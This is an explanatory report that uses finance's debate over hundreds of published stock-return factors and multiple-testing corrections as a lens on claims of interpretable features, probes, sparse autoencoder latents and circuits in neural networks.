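# Lessons from finance's factor zoo for claims of interpretable features in neural networks

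## Factors in stock returns and features in neural networks

In empirical finance, a factor is a characteristic of a company or its shares that researchers claim predicts stock returns. The standard example is cheapness. Shares with a low price relative to the company's accounting value have earned more than expensive ones over long periods. Papers also use "predictor" and "anomaly" to mean roughly the same thing. Finance journals have published several hundred factors since the 1970s, most of them based on the same historical data on American share prices. Economists have argued for more than a decade over how many of these factors reflect lasting patterns and how many are coincidences that any long enough search would find.

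Interpretability is the study of what happens inside neural networks, the layered programs behind chatbots and image recognisers. A network learns its internal workings during training instead of having them written by engineers, so researchers try to work them out afterwards. They report directions, features and circuits, which are parts of a network that they claim represent a concept or carry out a task. Software can now propose millions of candidates in a single run.

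Data mining means searching many candidates and reporting those that fit. It misleads only when a reader judges the best result as though it were the only one tested. Critics within interpretability have mostly drawn their warnings about this from brain imaging and psychology. Finance is a less common source, but its researchers have spent years counting and retesting their own findings and arguing over the results.

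### How to build a factor

Eugene Fama and Kenneth French devised the best-known version of the cheapness factor in 1993 and named it HML, for "high minus low". Hasler (2023), in *Is the Value Premium Smaller Than We Thought?*, sets out the recipe. At the end of each June the researcher takes the ordinary US stocks on the three main exchanges and divides them into small and big companies, at the median market value on the New York Stock Exchange. Separately, the researcher ranks the same stocks by book-to-market ratio, which is the company's accounting value divided by its market value, and cuts the ranking at the 30th and 70th percentiles. Stocks with a high ratio are cheap ("value" stocks) and stocks with a low ratio are expensive ("growth" stocks). The two divisions together produce six portfolios, in which bigger companies carry proportionally bigger weights. The return on the factor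 in any month is then

$$\text{HML} = \tfrac{1}{2}(\text{small value} + \text{big value}) - \tfrac{1}{2}(\text{small growth} + \text{big growth}).$$

The minus sign stands for short selling, in which the investor borrows the growth stocks, sells them, and gains if they fall. The sale pays for the value stocks, so on paper the position needs no money up front. A general rise or fall in the market moves both sides and largely cancels out, leaving the difference in returns between value and growth stocks. The researcher holds the portfolios until the following June, then sorts the stocks again.

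Most other factors are built more simply. The researcher sorts stocks on one characteristic into five or ten groups, buys the top group and shorts the bottom one. In *What Useful Alphas?*, Chen and Welch (2026) examine about 200 published factors, typically of this kind. The sort may use only information that investors had at the time. Companies publish their accounts months after the year they describe, so in *Open Source Cross-Sectional Asset Pricing*, Chen and Zimmermann (2021), who rebuilt hundreds of published characteristics from scratch, assume a six-month delay for annual accounts.

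Researchers also routinely check whether a new factor earns its return only because its stocks are unusually sensitive to a known factor, such as the market as a whole. In the standard method, which Cochrane (2011) describes in *Discount Rates*, they test whether the spread in average returns corresponds to a spread in exposure to the known factor. The part of the return that this exposure does not explain is the new factor's alpha.

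### From an average return to a t-statistic

Monthly returns are very noisy. In Hasler's reconstruction, HML earned an average of 0.39% a month between July 1963 and December 1991, with a standard deviation of 2.53%. A month one standard deviation below average therefore lost about 2.1%, more than five months of average gains. With that much noise, a factor whose true average return is zero could easily show a positive average.

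The t-statistic expresses how easily. It is the average divided by its standard error, and the standard error of an average shrinks with the square root of the number of observations. For a mean monthly return $\hat\mu$, a standard deviation $\hat\sigma$ and $T$ months,

$$t = \frac{\hat\mu}{\hat\sigma/\sqrt{T}}.$$

For HML over those 342 months, the rounded figures give 0.39 / (2.53 / 18.5), or about 2.85. Hasler reports 2.87 from the unrounded figures.

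Interpreting the t-statistic requires a null hypothesis, which describes what the data would look like if the effect did not exist. Here the null is that the true average return of the long-short portfolio is zero. The p-value is the probability, if the null were true, of a t-statistic at least as far from zero as the one observed. A t-statistic of about 2 corresponds to a p-value of 0.05, the usual threshold for significance in a single test, and HML's 2.87 corresponds to roughly 0.004. This p-value is not the probability that the value factor is a fluke, which also depends on how plausible the factor was beforehand and how many others its discoverers had tried.

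Investors more often quote the Sharpe ratio, the average return divided by its volatility, usually at an annual rate. Harvey and Liu (2015), in *Backtesting*, point out that it carries the same information as the t-statistic once the length of the sample is fixed. Twelve months multiply the average by 12, but they multiply the standard deviation only by the square root of 12, provided that one month's return has no bearing on the next. The annual Sharpe ratio is therefore $\sqrt{12}\,\hat\mu/\hat\sigma$, and substituting this into the formula above leaves

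$$t \approx \text{annual Sharpe ratio} \times \sqrt{\text{years}}.$$

An annual Sharpe ratio of 0.4 over 50 years gives a t-statistic of 2.8. Harvey and Liu's example strategy has a ratio of 0.75 over 20 years, which gives a t-statistic of 3.35 and a single-test p-value of 0.0008.

Few factors do as well as that. *Selecting and Testing Asset Pricing Models* (2026) lists annual ratios for a large set of factors from 1973 to 2021. The ratio is 0.32 for value and 0.48 for momentum (buying the past year's winners and shorting its losers), which is about the same as the stock market's 0.47. It is 0.18 for a factor based on the volatility of returns and 0.78 for one based on changes in return on equity.

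The formula implies that evidence accumulates slowly. A factor with a true ratio of 0.4 needs about 25 years of data before its expected t-statistic reaches 2, and a factor with a ratio of 0.2 needs 100. Among larger US stocks after 2005, Chen and Welch find a median ratio of 0.11, which would need about 330 years. The monthly series in French's *Description of Fama/French Factors* covers only 1,201 months, from July 1926 to July 2026. More money or computing power cannot make new months of data arrive faster, and every researcher who works on American stocks draws on the same series.

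### Activations, directions and probes

A neural network converts an input to an output through a series of layers. Each layer represents the input as a list of numbers, called activations. A language model has one such list for every token (a word or piece of a word), and in a large model each list contains thousands of numbers. The list is a vector, a point in a space with one dimension for each number.

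Most entries, or "neurons", do not stand for a single thing. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) recounts findings that single neurons respond to several unrelated kinds of input, and that attention heads, the components that move information between tokens, have the same problem. Researchers therefore often look for directions instead. A direction is a vector $d$ in the activation space, and it can span thousands of neurons. The claim attached to it is that the projection $d \cdot x$ of an activation $x$ measures how strongly some concept is present.

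Researchers can find a feature in two ways, and Sharkey and colleagues organise much of their review around the difference. A researcher can start with a concept and look for the part of the network that corresponds to it, or break the network into parts without deciding in advance what they mean, describe each part, and then test the description.

Probes belong to the concept-led approach. Suppose the concept is whether a statement is true. The researcher collects true and false statements, runs them through the network, records the activations at some layer, and fits a simple classifier, commonly a logistic regression:

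$$P(\text{true} \mid x) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(w \cdot x + b)}}.$$

The fitted vector $w$ is the direction, and the reported score is the share of unseen statements that the probe classifies correctly. A high score shows that someone can detect the concept from the activations, but not whether the network uses it. The probe may instead be detecting another difference between the two sets of statements, such as their length or subject.

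### Sparse autoencoders

Probes find only what researchers think to look for. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is the most prominent tool for working in the opposite order. It is a small second network whose task is to rewrite each activation vector as a sum of a few vectors from a large dictionary, and it learns the dictionary from the data. In its basic form,

$$h = \text{ReLU}(W_e x + b_e), \qquad \hat{x} = W_d h + b_d,$$

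where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Each entry of $h$ is a latent. Each column of the matrix $W_d$ is the direction belonging to one latent, and $h_i$ is the amount of that direction in the reconstruction $\hat{x}$. The dictionary usually has many times more latents than $x$ has entries. Training adjusts the weights to make the following loss small, on average, over a very large number of activations:

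$$L = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_i |h_i|.$$

The squared term measures how far the reconstruction is from the original. The sum penalizes every active latent, which drives most of them to zero, so a typical token activates only a small fraction of the dictionary. The columns of $W_d$ must have a fixed length, because otherwise training could avoid the penalty by making the latents tiny and the columns huge. The analyst chooses the weight $\lambda$. A higher $\lambda$ makes fewer latents fire but worsens the reconstruction. Newer designs often drop the penalty and keep only the $k$ largest latents, with $k$ chosen by the analyst.

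No term in $L$ measures meaning. The hypothesis is that a network represents the world with many concepts, only a few of which apply at any moment, and that training a dictionary to be sparse will recover those concepts. This often seems right, since many latents fire on a recognisable theme, but training would produce a dictionary even if the hypothesis were false. This report therefore uses "latent" for the unit itself and "feature" for a latent or direction that somebody has claimed has a meaning.

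### Circuits and ablation

While features concern what a network represents, a circuit is a claim about which of its components and connections carry out a particular behaviour. A well-known example comes from GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI language model. Given the text "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the model continues with "Mary". In 2022, Kevin Wang and colleagues attributed this behaviour to 26 of the model's 144 attention heads. Some of these heads detect the repeated name, others suppress it, and others copy the remaining name.

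Evidence for a circuit comes from intervening on the model. In an ablation, the researcher replaces a component's output with zeros or with its average over many inputs, and checks whether the model's behaviour changes. Patching is a finer version that replaces the output with the value it took on a different input, such as the same sentence with the names exchanged. Researchers can also ablate everything outside the proposed circuit. When Wang's team did this, the 26 heads alone kept 87% of the model's preference for the right name over the wrong one. This percentage is used to judge a circuit as accuracy is used to judge a probe, and it too depends on the analyst's choice of sentences, replacement values and measure of preference.

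### Labels from a language model

An SAE produces far more latents than people could read through, so researchers use language models to label them. OpenAI researchers introduced the usual procedure in 2023 for neurons, and others have since applied it to latents. A language model receives passages on which the unit fired strongly, with the strength marked at each token, and writes a short label such as "references to legal contracts". Then a model that has only the label predicts how strongly the unit will fire at each token of further passages. The score is the correlation between predicted and actual activations. In a cheaper variant, the model receives a mix of passages that do and do not activate the latent and tries to tell them apart using only the label, and the score is how often it succeeds.

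The OpenAI team labelled all 307,200 neurons of GPT-2 XL in this way, and just over 1,000 (about a third of one percent) had labels that scored at least 0.8. Labels for SAE latents tend to score better, which is one reason SAEs are popular. Such a score measures how well a label predicts when a unit fires. The procedure as described does not test how the unit affects the network's output.

### How many there are

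Cochrane coined the term "factor zoo" for the profusion of factors in his 2011 presidential address to the American Finance Association. He first asked which characteristics carry independent information about returns and which merely repeat others. Campbell Harvey, Yan Liu and Heqing Zhu later counted 316 factors and argued that the usual threshold for significance was too low for a field of that size. Harvey and Liu (2019), in *A Census of the Factor Zoo*, updated the list to January 2019 and detailed 382 factors, although the abstract gives the total as more than 400.

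Other counts range from about a dozen families to more than 400 anomalies, mainly because they count different things. The 2019 census includes economy-wide variables, such as unexpected inflation, as well as the characteristics of individual firms. Chen and Zimmermann count only firm characteristics and find 319 in 153 papers. Only 161 of the 319 had clearly predicted returns in the original publication. They also trace a much-quoted figure of 452 anomalies, from a study by Kewei Hou, Chen Xue and Lu Zhang, to 240 characteristics. The rest of that total comes from rebalancing the same strategies at different frequencies. Theis Jensen, Bryan Kelly and Lasse Pedersen study 153 factors in 93 countries and group them into 13 themes, according to Digital AI Finance's *The Factor Zoo and the Replication Crisis*.

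SAE dictionaries are far larger than the census of 382 factors. In 2024, OpenAI trained one with 16 million latents on the activations of GPT-4, and Anthropic trained one with 34 million on those of Claude 3 Sonnet, which is almost 90,000 latents for each factor in the census. In 2025, Anthropic studied Claude 3.5 Haiku with a related kind of dictionary, which had 30 million units and imitated the network's computation rather than its activations.

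That ratio exaggerates the difference. About 65% of the Sonnet latents never fired on the sample of text Anthropic checked, and nobody has published an argument for every one of the rest. A latent straight from training is more like one of the countless ratios a finance researcher could compute from company accounts than a factor in a journal. It becomes comparable to a published factor when somebody picks it out, names it and reports evidence for it. Interpretability has no standard census of such findings, so the number of latents is easier to establish than the number of claims made about them.

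### Matching the parts

The table pairs the elements of the two fields. The pairing is an analogy drawn here and does not come from either literature.

| Finance | Interpretability | Where the match is loose |
|---|---|---|
| Factor: a characteristic claimed to predict returns | Feature: a direction or latent claimed to stand for a concept | A factor has an exact formula; the meaning of a feature is usually a phrase in English |
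| All the signals one could compute from prices and accounts | All the latents in a dictionary, or all the directions a probe could pick | A dictionary has a known size, while nobody knows how many signals researchers have tried |
| History of monthly returns | Dataset of activations | The history grows by one month a month; activations cost only computing time |
| Null of zero average return | A randomised network, shuffled labels, or no null at all | Finance has a default null and interpretability does not |
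| Published t-statistic | Reported score: probe accuracy, label score, share of behaviour kept under ablation | The t-statistic has a known distribution under its null; most of the scores come without one |
| Returns after publication | New inputs, or a different model | Investors can trade a factor away after reading about it, while publication leaves the weights of an existing network unchanged |

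Some of the differences between the two fields favour interpretability. Its researchers can generate new data at will and change one component of a network while holding the rest fixed. Finance researchers can't rerun the 1987 stock market with cheap companies made expensive to see how returns would change.

The largest mismatch favours finance, which has one agreed outcome, while interpretability has none. Economists dispute which stocks to include, how to weight them and what trading costs to subtract, but they all accept that a factor is a claim about returns, and a worthless factor will eventually earn nothing in data that anyone can download. Interpretability researchers variously measure how well a probe classifies, how well a label predicts activations, or how much of a behaviour survives ablation. The same feature can pass one of these tests and fail another. For example, a latent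 may fire on exactly the texts its label describes, yet deleting it may leave the network's answers unchanged. Sharkey and colleagues come closest to a shared standard. They define understanding a network as being able to use knowledge of its mechanisms to predict its behaviour or achieve some other practical goal with it, but this still leaves each researcher to choose the behaviour or goal.

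## Correcting for hundreds of tests, and the dispute over how many factors are false

A t-statistic threshold of 2 suits a researcher who tests one idea once. A worthless factor, meaning one whose true average return is zero, then passes only 5% of the time. A researcher who tests 100 worthless factors should expect about five to pass, and if the tests are independent, the chance that none pass is less than 1%.

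The best of 100 worthless factors will usually pass easily. A worthless factor's t-statistic roughly follows a standard normal distribution. Researchers can turn a losing factor into a winning one by shorting the stocks they had planned to buy, so the size of the t-statistic matters but its sign doesn't. The largest absolute value averages about 2.7 among 100 independent worthless factors and 3.4 among 1,000. The value factor's t-statistic of 2.87 is about what the best of 150 such factors would produce. Value may still be real, but nobody can interpret the 2.87 without some idea of how many other factors people tried.

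### Two ways to count mistakes

The family-wise error rate (FWER) is the probability that at least one accepted finding is false. The false discovery rate (FDR) is the expected share of accepted findings that are false. If researchers accept $R$ findings and $V$ of them are false, then

$$\text{FWER} = \Pr(V \ge 1), \qquad \text{FDR} = E\left[\frac{V}{R}\right],$$

where $V/R$ counts as zero if they accept nothing.

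Harvey, Liu and Zhu (2016), in *… and the Cross-Section of Expected Returns*, illustrate the difference with 700 imaginary factors, of which 550 are worthless and 150 are real. The t-statistics of the real ones average 2. At the usual 5% threshold, about 28 worthless factors pass by luck, along with about 77 real ones. Their simulation gives an FWER of 100% and an FDR of 26%. The threshold limits the share of worthless factors that pass, but the share of passing factors that are worthless also depends on how many real factors were in the pool.

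About 73 of the 150 real factors fail in this example. A higher threshold would remove some of the 28 mistakes but also lose more of the real factors. Every rule for multiple testing involves this tradeoff. Rules that limit the FWER become very strict when there are many tests, because they guard against even one mistake. Harvey and colleagues report thresholds for both error rates but do not say which one finance should use.

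### Four rules applied to ten p-values

Suppose a researcher sorts $M$ p-values from the smallest, $p_{(1)}$, to the largest, $p_{(M)}$, and will tolerate an error rate of $\alpha$, here 5%.

For $M$ tests, Bonferroni's rule accepts a finding if its p-value is at most $\alpha/M$. Each worthless factor then has at most an $\alpha/M$ chance of passing, so the chance that any of them passes is at most $\alpha$, however the tests depend on one another.

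Holm's rule goes through the p-values from smallest to largest, compares $p_{(k)}$ with $\alpha/(M+1-k)$, and stops at the first one that exceeds its threshold. The threshold rises at each step because fewer candidates remain. The rule still keeps the FWER at or below $\alpha$, and it never yields fewer findings than Bonferroni's.

The Benjamini-Hochberg rule limits the FDR. The researcher finds the largest $k$ for which

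$$p_{(k)} \le \frac{k}{M}\,\alpha$$

and accepts the $k$ smallest p-values. To see why, suppose that $k$ findings have p-values at or below some threshold $p$. Even if all $M$ factors were worthless, only about $Mp$ would pass by luck, so the false share is at most about $Mp/k$. The rule picks the loosest threshold at which this ratio stays within $\alpha$.

This reasoning needs the tests to be independent or, as Komiyama, Nakagawa and colleagues (2021), in *Controlling False Discovery Rates under Cross-Sectional Correlations*, note, positively correlated in particular ways. The Benjamini-Yekutieli rule covers every form of dependence by dividing each threshold by

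$$c(M) = 1 + \tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{1}{3} + \dots + \tfrac{1}{M},$$

which is 2.93 for ten tests and about 6.3 for 316.

The table applies the rules to ten invented p-values. Each of the last four columns gives the threshold that the p-value in that row must meet.

| Rank | p-value | Bonferroni | Holm | Benjamini-Hochberg | Benjamini-Yekutieli |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0001 | 0.005 | 0.0050 | 0.005 | 0.0017 |
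| 2 | 0.0008 | 0.005 | 0.0056 | 0.010 | 0.0034 |
| 3 | 0.004 | 0.005 | 0.0063 | 0.015 | 0.0051 |
| 4 | 0.006 | 0.005 | 0.0071 | 0.020 | 0.0068 |
| 5 | 0.012 | 0.005 | 0.0083 | 0.025 | 0.0085 |
| 6 | 0.028 | 0.005 | 0.0100 | 0.030 | 0.0102 |
| 7 | 0.04 | 0.005 | 0.0125 | 0.035 | 0.0119 |
| 8 | 0.2 | 0.005 | 0.0167 | 0.040 | 0.0137 |
| 9 | 0.5 | 0.005 | 0.0250 | 0.045 | 0.0154 |
| 10 | 0.8 | 0.005 | 0.0500 | 0.050 | 0.0171 |
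| **Number accepted** | 7 without correction | 3 | 4 | 6 | 4 |

Without correction, seven of the ten p-values fall below 0.05. Bonferroni accepts three factors. Holm also accepts the fourth, because its p-value of 0.006 is below 0.0071. Benjamini-Hochberg accepts six, because the ratio $Mp/k$ is 10 × 0.028 / 6, or 4.7%, at the sixth p-value and rises above the 5% limit, to 5.7%, at the seventh. Benjamini-Yekutieli accepts four. The factor with a p-value of 0.012 passes only Benjamini-Hochberg, though the evidence for it is the same under all four corrections.

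### How Harvey, Liu and Zhu reached 3.0

Harvey and colleagues drew their 316 factors from 313 articles, 63 of them working papers. Researchers had discovered about one factor a year in the 1980s, rising to about 18 a year in the decade before the study. Harvey and colleagues obtained t-statistics for the factors and looked for the threshold each rule implied.

They first treated the 316 factors as if they were the only ones anyone had ever tried. Bonferroni's rule would then require a p-value of at most 0.05/316, or about 0.00016, which corresponds to a t-statistic of 3.78. The Benjamini-Yekutieli rule gives a threshold of 3.39 for an FDR of 1% and 2.78 for an FDR of 5%. Bonferroni's threshold rises with every new factor, and they projected that it would reach 4.00 by 2032. The Benjamini-Yekutieli threshold levels off because the rule limits the proportion of false discoveries, not their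 number.

These figures are too low if researchers also tried factors that they never published. Harvey and colleagues assumed that every result with a t-statistic above 2.57 had been published, fitted a curve to the t-statistics in that region, and extended it below 2.57 to estimate how many weaker results were missing. They concluded that 71% of all the factors researchers had tried were unpublished. Accounting for these raised the Benjamini-Yekutieli threshold for an FDR of 5% from 2.78 to 3.18. The more lenient Benjamini-Hochberg threshold was 3.05.

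Harvey and colleagues also built a model in which the returns on different factors can be correlated. A share of the factors that researchers try have a true average return of exactly zero. The true returns of the rest follow an exponential distribution, so small returns are more common than large ones. The model assumes that results with t-statistics below 1.96 are never published and that half of those between 1.96 and 2.57 are. They then searched for the settings that best reproduced the number of published factors and the spread of their t-statistics. Assuming a correlation of 0.2 between factors, which they considered realistic, they estimated that researchers had tried 1,378 factors and that 44% of these had a true average return of zero. Holding the FWER to 5% would require a t-statistic of at least 3.91, and holding the FDR to 1% would require at least 2.95.

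Based on this range of results, they recommended requiring a t-statistic above 3.0 for a new factor. They thought even that was probably lenient, because their list covered only prominent journals and a small selection of working papers. They would accept a somewhat lower threshold, though not as low as 2.0, for a factor derived from economic theory, because theory leaves less room for data mining. They also argued that later researchers should face a stricter test than earlier ones because the easiest discoveries are gone, the history of stock returns grows slowly, and computers have made it easy to try factors that nobody had much reason to believe in.

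Of 296 published factors that had passed the usual test, they also counted 158 (53%) as false discoveries under Bonferroni, 142 (48%) under Holm, 132 (45%) under Benjamini-Yekutieli at 1%, and 80 (27%) under Benjamini-Yekutieli at 5%. They argued that "most claimed research findings in financial economics are likely false", but only the Bonferroni count is a majority.

### Chen's upper limit on the false share

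Andrew Chen, an economist at the Federal Reserve Board, reached nearly the opposite conclusion. Chen (2021), in *Most claimed statistical findings in cross-sectional return predictability are likely true*, derives an upper limit on the FDR that takes a few lines of algebra. Consider every factor that researchers have tried, published or not. Let $\pi$ be the share whose true average return is zero, and let $S$ be the share with a t-statistic above 2 in absolute value. About 5% of the worthless factors pass by luck, so by Bayes' rule

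$$\text{FDR} \approx \frac{5\% \times \pi}{S} \le \frac{5\%}{S}.$$

The inequality holds because $\pi$ cannot exceed 1. The Benjamini-Hochberg rule uses the same ratio to find the threshold for a chosen FDR, whereas Chen sets the threshold at 2 and solves for the FDR.

Nobody knows $S$, because most failed attempts go unpublished. Chen therefore estimates a likely lower bound from deliberate data mining. He, Alejandro Lopez-Lira and Tom Zimmermann had mechanically generated about 29,000 long-short strategies from company accounts, without regard to theory. Of these, 33% had t-statistics above 2, compared with the 5% that luck alone would produce. Chen argues that researchers guided by theory should succeed at least as often as a program without it. If so, $S$ is at least 0.33 and the FDR is at most 5% / 0.33, or 15%. Two other teams mined accounting data by different methods, and in most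 of their tests at least 20% of strategies passed, which limits the FDR to 25%.

The limit of 15% assumes that every strategy is worthless ($\pi = 1$), but the mined data rule this out. A worthless strategy has a 38.3% chance of a t-statistic between −0.5 and 0.5, so if all of the roughly 29,300 strategies were worthless, about 11,200 would fall in that range. Only about 6,300 do, or 21.5%. Even if all 6,300 are worthless, at most 0.215 / 0.383, or 56%, of the whole collection can be worthless. Multiplying 15% by 0.56 lowers the limit to 9%.

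Chen checks the result by a route that does not depend on mined strategies. He assumes that the t-statistics of all attempts, ignoring their signs, follow an exponential distribution, which implies a great many unpublished results close to zero. Under that assumption, the average t-statistic of all attempts equals the average published one minus 2, and the limit becomes

$$\text{FDR} \le 5\% \times e^{\,2/(\bar t - 2)},$$

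where $\bar t$ is the published average. Harvey and colleagues' own collection has an average of about 4.2, which gives 12%. The least favourable of the five collections that Chen examined is a set of replications by Heiko Jacobs and Sebastian Müller. Its average is 3.1, and the limit is 32%.

The weighting of stocks within the portfolios makes more difference than any of this. The 15% and 9% come from portfolios that hold equal amounts of every stock, which gives tiny companies as much influence as giants. Chen repeated the exercise with holdings in proportion to company size. Only 10.7% of the mined strategies then had t-statistics above 2, and the limits rose to 47% and 41%. When he adjusted the returns for exposure to the market, the limits fell to 29% and 22%. All of these limits are below half, so the claim that most findings are true still holds, but only narrowly for unadjusted returns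 in the size-weighted portfolios.

The assumption that researchers succeed at least as often as a mining program is plausible but cannot be checked directly. A researcher who reworks a bad idea twenty times before giving up adds twenty failures to the total, and enough people doing this could push $S$ below 0.33. Chen's limit also covers only factors that researchers test through long-short returns, whereas Harvey and colleagues' list includes economy-wide variables such as consumption growth. Chen calls a factor "true" if its average return differed from zero. He does not claim that the published explanation is right or that the return will last, and he notes that trading costs would have eliminated the profits in recent years.

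### When "insignificant" becomes "false"

Chen also found that Harvey and colleagues' own estimates imply a low FDR. When he simulated their model with their preferred settings, about 9% of the factors with t-statistics above 2 had a true average return of zero, the same as his own tighter limit. The two papers' numbers therefore differ very little.

He traces the disagreement to the word "false". In statistics, a false discovery is a finding that passes a test although the null is true. But the 158 false discoveries that Harvey and colleagues counted under Bonferroni were factors that failed its test. A factor can fail because it is worthless, or because it is real but its record is too short or too noisy to clear the threshold. Bonferroni sets a very high threshold to make even one mistake among hundreds of tests unlikely. It does not estimate how many mistakes there are.

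Chen's simulation shows how much the two meanings differ. Some of the factors that fail Bonferroni's test have a true average return of 0.75% a month, and a few have 1.5%. The simulation sets these returns, so luck has not inflated them. By comparison, the value factor earned 0.39% a month in the sample described earlier. Chen argues that calling such factors false makes the term economically meaningless and makes truth depend on which test a researcher prefers.

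Chen is right on this point, and Harvey and colleagues' paper contains the evidence for it. Their example of imaginary factors distinguishes the two ideas, since it includes real factors that fail the test and remain unpublished. They also remark that their model yields a surprisingly large number of real factors, but explain that many are tiny, with around 70% having an annual Sharpe ratio below 0.5. Their case for a stricter threshold does not depend on most findings being false, since a journal can reasonably want an FDR of 1% even if the present rate is 9%.

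### Whether published results can settle the threshold

Chen (2018), in *Do t-Statistic Hurdles Need to be Raised?*, disputes the threshold as well. He starts from the formula above, which implies that if 5% is an acceptable FDR, the usual threshold is too low only when $\pi$, the worthless share of all attempts, exceeds $S$, the share that pass. Suppose 1,000 factors are worthless, 1,000 are real, and 1,000 of the 2,000 pass. About 50 of the factors that pass are worthless, so the FDR is about 5% and the usual threshold is adequate, even after 2,000 tests.

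Deciding whether to raise the threshold therefore requires knowing $\pi$, and published results contain almost no information about it. Worthless factors mostly have small t-statistics, and those are the results that go unpublished. Chen illustrates the problem by changing the worthless share in Harvey and colleagues' model from 44% to zero and leaving everything else alone. The predicted t-statistics hardly changed above 2.57, where Harvey and colleagues assumed the published record was complete. But the threshold needed for an FDR of 5% fell from 2.27 to zero, because there is no reason to reject any factor if all of them are real.

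He then fitted a similar model to 183 published factors and refitted it to many random resamples of them to see how much the results varied. The 90% confidence interval for the threshold ran from 0 to 3.0. This evidence gives the profession no more reason to raise its threshold than to keep it or abolish it. Harvey and colleagues had given no margins of error for their thresholds.

The same exercise gave a much firmer answer about published factors. At most 22% of them were false, with 95% confidence, and their t-statistics were too large by at most 28%. This is because a worthless factor very rarely produces a t-statistic of 4, so nearly all results that large come from real factors unless worthless attempts vastly outnumber real ones. Chen notes that the argument fails if $\pi$ is around 90% or more.

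Chen also objects to the Benjamini-Yekutieli rule, which Harvey and colleagues used for several of their figures. For about 300 tests, dividing by $c(M)$ has the same effect as assuming that $\pi$ is 6.3, or that 630% of the factors are worthless. The rule therefore gives a higher threshold whatever the data look like. Its inventors described the correction as "very often unneeded". The Benjamini-Hochberg rule, which in effect sets $\pi$ to 1, is milder but also biased toward a higher threshold. Chen reports that Yoav Benjamini and Yosef Hochberg's first draft, from 1989, estimated $\pi$ from the data, but that they published the simpler version after years of rejections.

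### Judging factors in groups

All the rules so far take each factor's estimated return as given and only change how high it must be to pass. *Is There a Replication Crisis in Finance?* (Jensen, Kelly and Pedersen, 2023), the study of 153 factors in 93 countries mentioned earlier, changes the estimates themselves. It estimates each factor's alpha, measured against the market as a whole.

Their method is Bayesian, which means that it combines the data with a prior, a description of what one would expect before seeing them. For a single factor the prior is that the true alpha is probably near zero, with a standard deviation of $\tau$. If the factor earned an average alpha of $\hat\alpha$ over $T$ months, and its monthly returns have a standard deviation of $\sigma$, the best estimate of its true alpha is

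$$\kappa\,\hat\alpha, \qquad \kappa = \frac{\tau^2}{\tau^2 + \sigma^2/T}.$$

Since $\kappa$ is less than 1, this shrinks the estimate towards zero. The shrinkage is large when the record is short or noisy and very small when there is plenty of data. For a typical American factor with 35 years of returns, $\kappa$ is about 0.9.

The full model is hierarchical, so related factors inform one another. It treats the alpha of a particular factor in a particular region as a sum:

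$$\alpha = \text{theme} + \text{characteristic} + \text{remainder}.$$

For the US book-to-market factor, all measures of cheapness share the first term, book-to-market factors in every country share the second, and only the US version has the third. Each term has its own prior centred on zero. Jensen and colleagues estimate the widths of these priors from the data, which is called empirical Bayes. If average alphas vary widely across themes, the prior on theme effects is wider and the model shrinks those effects less.

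Each estimate therefore moves towards those of its relatives as well as towards zero. A factor with a strong record loses much of its estimated alpha if most others in its theme failed, and less if they did well. The margin of error also narrows because there is more relevant evidence. One American factor, which sorts companies by the yearly change in the accounting value of their shareholders' equity, shows both effects. From American data alone, its estimated alpha is 0.22% a month with a standard error of 0.095%, a ratio of 2.3. Its foreign versions did worse, so including them cuts the estimate to 0.13%. The standard error narrows to 0.077%, but the ratio still falls to 1.7, below the usual threshold.

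Jensen and colleagues summarise their results as a replication rate, the share of factors that are significant when retested. They start from the 35% that Kewei Hou, Chen Xue and Lu Zhang reported in a large replication study, and change one thing at a time.

| Change | Replication rate |
|---|---|
| Hou, Xue and Zhang's figure | 35% |
| Longer history, 15 more factors, different portfolio construction | 55.6% |
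| Leave out factors that the original papers had not found significant | 61.3% |
| Test alpha instead of the raw return | 82.4% |
| Add the Benjamini-Yekutieli correction | 75.6% |
| Use the hierarchical model instead of that correction | 82.4% |
| Apply the model to factors averaged across the world | 82.4% |

Economists have argued most about the multiple-testing correction, which lowers the rate by about 7 percentage points. Switching from raw returns to alpha raises it by 21 points. Most of the difference between 35% and 82% comes from decisions about which factors to include and how to measure them.

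The hierarchical model gives the same rate for American factors as no correction, 98 out of 119. Jensen and colleagues call this a coincidence. Shrinking the estimates removes some discoveries, pooling the evidence adds others, and here the two effects happened to balance.

They also tested whether the stricter rule makes better decisions. Each year they identified the factors that their model accepted and the Benjamini-Yekutieli rule rejected, then measured those factors' returns in the years after the original studies' data ended. If the factors were false, they should have earned an alpha close to zero. In the United States they earned 0.35% a month, with a t-statistic of 5.1. This is the best evidence in the debate that strict corrections discard real factors, because the original studies did not use these returns. Stricter thresholds also require more data. A factor with an annual Sharpe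 ratio of 0.5 needs about 15 years of data to reach a t-statistic of 1.96 and about 31 years to reach 2.78.

Unpublished failures could still distort the priors, because large alphas look more common when only successes are published. Jensen and colleagues therefore re-estimated the priors using Harvey and colleagues' figures for unpublished factors. The American replication rate fell only to 81.5%, or 79.8% under a more pessimistic assumption. It was also fairly stable across company sizes, at 77.3% among the largest fifth of stocks and 68.1% among the very smallest.

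To form the themes, they used an algorithm to group factors whose returns moved together after removing the effect of the market. They settled on 13 themes: accruals, debt issuance, investment, leverage, low risk, momentum, profit growth, profitability, quality, seasonality, size, short-term reversal and value. At least half of the factors in each theme replicated, except in size and leverage. When they combined all 13 themes into the portfolio with the best historical balance of return and risk, ten made a significant positive contribution. They conclude that the factor zoo consists largely of variations on about a dozen ideas, and they consider this a strength because each variation adds evidence about the underlying idea.

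Their estimate that only 0.1% of the factors their model accepts are false needs more caution. They count a factor as false only if its true alpha is zero or negative, and their bell-shaped prior gives no special weight to exactly zero. A factor with a true alpha of 0.01% a month, too small for any investor to notice, therefore counts as true. Harvey and colleagues' model, by contrast, puts 44% of all attempts at exactly zero. Kelly and Pedersen also work for AQR Capital Management, an investment firm, as the paper discloses. The paper's data and code are public, so others can check the calculations.

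### What is still in dispute

| Study | A factor counts as false if | Estimated false share |
|---|---|---|
| Harvey and colleagues | it fails the corrected test | 27% to 53% of published factors, depending on the test |
| Chen | its true average return is zero | at most 9% or 15% with equal weights, and up to 47% with weights by company size |
| Jensen and colleagues | its true alpha is zero or negative | 0.1% of the factors that their model accepts |

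If "false" means that a factor has no return at all, none of these researchers' estimates implies that most published factors are false. The researchers also agree that published returns are too high on average, and that a factor with a t-statistic well above 3 is rarely a fluke.

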